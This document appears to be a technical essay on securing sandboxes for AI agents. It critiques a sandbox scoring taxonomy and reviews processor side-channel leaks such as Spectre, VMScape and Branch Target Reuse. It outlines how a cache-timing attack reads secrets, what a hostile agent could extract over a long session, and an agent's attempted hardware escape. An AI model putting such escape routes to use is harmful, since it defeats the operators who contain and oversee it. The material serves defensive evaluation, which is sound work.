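An operator choosing a sandbox would like a score that takes all this into account. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, looked for one. OWASP and MITRE publish catalogues of threats, NIST's framework covers how organisations manage risk, and RAND's five security levels concern the theft of model weights. The Cloud Security Alliance's scheme grades how much an agent may do without a human, but doesn't grade the sandbox.

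The closest match was the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026. It covers seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of the agent's actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score:

| Strength | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the rule |
| 1 | The sandboxed program can ignore the rule |
| 2 | Software outside the program's control enforces it, but an operator could reconfigure it |
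| 3 | A kernel enforces it irreversibly |
| 4 | The protected resource isn't in the sandbox at all |

The taxonomy covers granted access, with separate layers for files, network and credentials. But the strength score measures how firmly a sandbox enforces a rule, while the four incidents depended on what the rule allowed or whether it was in force.

The taxonomy lists a credential proxy as an example of strength 4. Docker's design fits that description, yet the flaw exposed the keys. Cowork's guest kernel kept ordinary users away from the Mac's files, which suggests a 3, but an attacker who controls that kernel can ignore that restriction, which means a 1. A microVM should score above 1 only for controls enforced outside the guest.

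TechRadar's author scored the network layer of OpenAI's sandbox at 2. The taxonomy treats data theft as addressed if files, network and credentials all score at least 2, so the network layer met the threshold. The author thought credentials scored only 0 or 1, and OpenAI had published too little about the file system to score it.

The taxonomy's rule for combining products is also risky. It takes the highest score that any product achieves at each layer. This is reasonable when data has to pass every check on its way out, because the strongest check decides. It fails when there are several ways out, because an attacker will choose the weakest. A safer score for a layer would be

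score = minimum over all routes of (maximum strength of the checks on that route).

Suppose web traffic passes through a proxy of strength 2 and then a firewall of strength 3, while DNS queries pass no check. The taxonomy's rule gives the network layer a 3. The safer rule gives the web route a 3 and the DNS route a 0, so the layer gets a 0. A tester needs a complete list of routes to use the safer rule, and the audit provides one.

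Most of the taxonomy's scores for its 26 products are based on documentation rather than hands-on testing. AgentCore's Sandbox mode would have received a high network score based on its documentation until BeyondTrust tested it. The taxonomy project also provides a tool for checking a running sandbox, which is more useful to an operator than the published scores if it tries every route.

Anthropic's Claude Code documentation rates the isolation of virtual machines such as Firecracker's as "Excellent (with correct setup)". That is a fair description of the technology, but the rating doesn't account for what the operator lets the guest access. A microVM with an empty disk would get the same rating as one that can write to its user's home folder.

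According to a TechRadar article, the taxonomy also doesn't score how quickly a warning reaches a person or what happens once containment has failed. Both matter for access the operator has granted, because its misuse often looks normal. Amazon's logs could show an attacker's actions as ordinary application activity, and Docker's didn't record the use of the key. According to OpenAI, its agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May. An internal team saw signs of this within days, but the alert that uncovered the intrusion came on 19 July. An operator can limit the damage before misuse is detected by giving each session its own narrow credential that can be cancelled separately, as Anthropic does for Cowork. OpenAI's response includes regular automated security tests and tighter limits on what its sandboxes can reach.

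## Leaks through the shared processor

A guest with no shared folder, network connection or credential still shares a processor with the host, and usually with other guests. Researchers demonstrated leaks through the processor between Firecracker microVMs in 2023 and from a VMM to its own guest in 2025, and found more leaks in 2026.

### How a discarded guess reveals data

Processors work much faster than memory can deliver data, so they predict what a program will do next and start on it early, which is called speculative execution. For example, a program may check that a position lies inside a table before reading the table there. If the check has to wait for slow memory, the processor may predict from earlier runs that it will pass and read the table at once. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results.

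The discarded work leaves a trace in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. In outline, an attacker exploits it like this:

1. The attacker causes a wrong guess that makes the processor work briefly with a secret byte.
2. The discarded instructions use the byte to choose one of 256 places in memory to read, which loads that place into the cache.
3. The processor notices the mistake and undoes everything except the change to the cache.
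4. The attacker times a read of each place. The fastest one reveals the byte.

Spectre attacks mislead the branch predictor, the part of a core that makes the guesses. The predictor learns from whatever ran on the core before, so an attacker can train it and then wait for the victim to run. The victim's code then reads memory it is allowed to access and leaks the contents. Microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) attacks instead pick up data left in small buffers inside the core that every program's data passes through. Both kinds of attack work even if KVM manages the memory translation tables perfectly.

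Either kind can work between two microVMs that share a core, whether they take turns on it or run at the same time through SMT. It can also work between a guest and its own VMM, which share a vCPU thread.

### Firecracker under known attacks in 2023

Weissman and colleagues tried published demonstration attacks on Firecracker 1.0.0 and 1.4.0, the newest version in July 2023, using one server with an Intel Skylake processor and Linux 5.10. In the tests between tenants, the attacker ran in one microVM and a test program that handled a known secret ran in another. The server ran older microcode (the processor's own updatable code) because newer microcode would have turned off a feature that some attacks need.

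They tested two groups of MDS attacks, Medusa and RIDL, against two host settings. One turns SMT off, and the other makes Linux clear the core's buffers before it switches to less trusted code.

| Attacks | Worked in Firecracker | Stopped by SMT off alone | Stopped by buffer clearing alone | Stopped by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medusa | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| RIDL and related | 7 | 5 | 1 | 7 |

Firecracker's recommendations omitted buffer clearing. An operator who followed them and only turned SMT off could still have been vulnerable to four of the five Medusa attacks, unless the Linux distribution cleared the buffers by default. Buffer clearing in the guest's kernel alone stopped only two of the twelve attacks, and an agent with root in the guest could turn it off.

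Virtualization itself made little difference. It blocked one attack, which relied on an instruction that the host emulates for guests. However, one Medusa attack worked between microVMs but not between ordinary processes on the same server, probably because of how virtualization handles memory addresses.

The Spectre tests ran with all the recommended kernel defences on. Attacks that mislead the processor about whether a check will pass still leaked data between microVMs, even when the microVMs took turns on one hardware thread, as they would with SMT off. One variant worked only when they took turns. Attacks that mislead the processor about where a jump leads worked between microVMs only when both ran on the core at the same time. Weissman and colleagues write in their summary that both kinds leak with SMT off, but their measurements show this only for the first. They also turned off memory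 address randomisation in the host and the guests, which made the attacks easier than they would be on a production server.

Linux has extra protections for the host's kernel at the points where a guest starts and stops, and Weissman and colleagues judged the kernel likely to be safe from these Spectre attacks. Those protections did not cover the VMM.

### VMScape and the guest's own VMM

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, a Spectre attack in which a guest reads the memory of the VMM that runs it. Linux already cleared the branch predictor when a core switched from one guest to another or from one process to another. But a guest and its VMM belong to the same process, so the predictions the guest had trained remained when the VMM ran.

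The attack targeted QEMU in its default configuration. According to Briefly's *VMSCAPE Spectre vulnerability leaks cloud secrets*, it read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 processor, and found and extracted a disk-encryption key within 772 seconds. Reading the key would take only a second or two at that speed, so most of the time was probably spent finding it. Reading a gigabyte would take about a year.

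Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* describes this as reading arbitrary data from the host's memory, with a direct path to stealing data from neighbouring virtual machines. The measured leak was narrower because it came from the memory of the attacker's own QEMU process. It would expose other customers only if that process held something that also gives access to their data, such as a storage key shared by all VMMs.

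Firecracker also runs each guest in the same process as its VMM, so the missing separation affected it. But the researchers built their attack for QEMU, so an attacker would have to find suitable code in Firecracker and adapt the attack to it. Firecracker may also hold fewer secrets if the operator has another host process decrypt disks and add credentials.

The ETH Zurich attack worked on AMD's Zen processors from the first generation to the fifth and on Intel's Coffee Lake. The kernel's developers apply their fix to more processors, and the Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page also lists Skylake, Cascade Lake, and Alder Lake and newer, among others. With the fix, Linux clears the predictor after a guest runs and before the VMM's code runs, but skips this when KVM can handle the guest's request alone. If SMT is on, full protection also requires a setting that stops one hardware thread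 from influencing the other's predictions.

The slowdown depends on how often guests return control to the VMM. In *VMSCAPE optimization for BHI variant*, a proposal for a faster fix, Intel engineer Gupta (2025) measured network traffic between guest and host on a recent Intel server. Clearing the whole predictor reduced speed by up to 12.5%, though several tests showed no loss. On newer Intel processors, clearing only the record of recent branches is enough, and this reduced speed by at most 3.8%.

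Some operators also had to wait for the fix. Ubuntu released it for one of its AWS kernels on 19 November 2025, about ten weeks after the disclosure (*USN-7861-4*).

### Leaks disclosed in 2026

In September 2026, researchers in Amsterdam and Italy disclosed Branch Target Reuse, a variant of Spectre v2 that threatens programs that generate machine code as they run (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). The Linux kernel generates such code for classic BPF, the language of seccomp filters. When the kernel replaces this code with something else at the same address, the processor's branch predictor may still send it to the old destination. The researchers used this to read kernel memory on Intel machines and obtain the root password's hash, a scrambled form of the password.

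Reported leak rates for the Spectre-v2 BTR attack differ by a factor of about 700. Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* gives 8 bytes a second, and TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives 5.4 to 5.7 kilobytes a second. The researchers built two attacks, so the figures may describe different ones.

The attacker has to load filters into the kernel whose memory they want to read. A guest can do this only to its own kernel, which root in the guest can already read. An agent in an ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so the attack could reveal the host's memory. The usual advice to stop unprivileged users from loading newer BPF programs doesn't help, because they can still load classic BPF. Linux now clears the predictor when it reuses this memory.

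In November, Google Cloud warned about three flaws in Turin, AMD's fifth-generation server processors. AMD had disclosed two of them for earlier processors in July 2025 and said then that its Zen 5 designs, which include Turin, were not vulnerable; the third was new. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that Google had already blocked attacks between virtual machines and from a virtual machine to the host. Customers who rent whole Turin servers and run their own hypervisor have to install fixes themselves, and Debian's stable releases had no fix on the day of the report. AMD rates the attacks as highly complex, and neither company reported any real-world attacks.

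### What can reveal a leak

A speculative attack needs no system calls. The attacker's code runs ordinary instructions and reads a clock built into the processor, so a seccomp filter has no call to block. The kernel that Weissman and colleagues tested did turn off one risky kind of speculation for any process with a filter, but that protection doesn't depend on the list of allowed calls that an audit examines.

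A fuzzer that looks for crashes also misses these leaks, because they don't change any result that the host's code computes. HyperPill couldn't trigger one at all, since it runs the host's code in a software emulator without a real branch predictor. Kani's proofs don't rule out these leaks either, because the proofs cover the values a program computes and not the traces it leaves in a cache.

Operators usually start with processor makers' advisories, which state which models a flaw affects and which updates fix it. The Turin case shows that these advisories can be wrong for more than a year, so operators need to check them again after a purchase.

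Linux also reports its defences in a set of status files, one for each known class of flaw. The file for VMScape shows whether the processor is vulnerable and which fix is active. These reports can also mislead. Weissman and colleagues found leaks that one reported defence should have stopped. The cause was probably a Linux bug that disabled that defence whenever another was on. From inside a rented virtual machine, an operator running microVMs can't see the settings of the provider's server. On Google's Turin machines, a patched kernel can turn on its defences only after Google updates the processor information that the virtual machine receives and the customer stops and restarts the virtual machine. Google gives customers no way to tell when the update has arrived.

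An operator can test a defence by replaying a known attack from one microVM against a test secret in another, first with the defence off to show that the attack works on that processor, and then with it on. A fuzzer can also search for new leaks by running the same code twice, changing only the secret, and comparing the traces left in the cache. Any consistent difference is a leak, even if the program behaves correctly both times. Both methods test a specific processor model and microcode version, so the operator has to repeat them when either changes.

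### What a leak gives a hostile agent

Like PwnEscape's memory leak, a working leak through the processor breaks the containment claim even though the attacker can't run anything on the host.

Agents are well placed to use slow leaks because they can run arbitrary code for hours. At VMScape's speed, an eight-hour session could read about 900 kilobytes, enough for thousands of keys if the attacker knows where they are. A leak can also reveal where the host has placed code and data in memory. Hosts randomize these addresses so that an attacker with a memory error doesn't know what to overwrite, and VMScape defeated this protection for the kernel. An attacker who could trigger an error like the one in Firecracker's PCI transport would have a better chance of exploiting it after learning the layout of the VMM's memory.

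Software flaws have so far been an easier way out of a sandbox than hardware leaks, as the Trail of Bits agent found when its hardware attacks proved too unreliable. That was one agent on one machine. Hardware leaks should matter more to attackers as operators close the software routes.

### The price of not sharing

Turning SMT off, as Firecracker's production guidance recommends, can reduce a processor's computing power by up to 30%, according to a figure Weissman and colleagues cite. With a 30% loss, an operator needs about 43% more servers for the same work. AWS still turns SMT off on Lambda, but customers take turns on the same cores, so attacks that don't need two threads running at once remain possible.

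Flatcar, a Linux distribution for servers that run containers, has a setting that limits the performance loss by turning SMT off only if a known flaw in the processor requires it. According to its documentation, this doesn't protect against undiscovered flaws.

Dedicating a core to each customer removes most leaks between customers, and SMT can stay on if both threads serve the same customer. However, the core can sit idle for much of a session while the agent waits for the model. A hypothetical agent that uses its core 10% of the time would need about ten times as much processor capacity on a dedicated core as on a fully shared one.

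| Arrangement | Who can still leak to whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Many customers, SMT on | Customers running together or in turns on a core; a VMM to its guest | None |
| Many customers, SMT off | Customers taking turns on a core; a VMM to its guest | Up to 30% of computing power |
| One customer per core | A VMM to its guest; a few leaks that cross between cores | Idle cores |
| One customer per server | The customer's own guests and the host to each other | Idle servers |

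Encrypting each guest's memory also protects its data, and Kaspersky reports that AMD's version, SEV, added protection against VMScape. Encryption is weaker against an attacker who has already reached the host. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes an attack in which someone who controls the host runs a thread beside an encrypted guest and interferes with the guest's execution. This can reveal the guest's keys or let the attacker run code inside it. AMD has released microcode fixes, and one of the researchers advised temporarily turning off SMT for guests that need especially high integrity.

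A company that runs only its own agents on a server has no other customers to protect, so it can reasonably leave SMT on and rely on the kernel's default defences. Its agents may still hold different credentials, and the host may hold keys that none of them should see. Moving those keys to another machine costs far less than leaving cores idle. A developer's laptop is harder to protect this way, because the agent's guest shares the few cores with the developer's browser and password manager.
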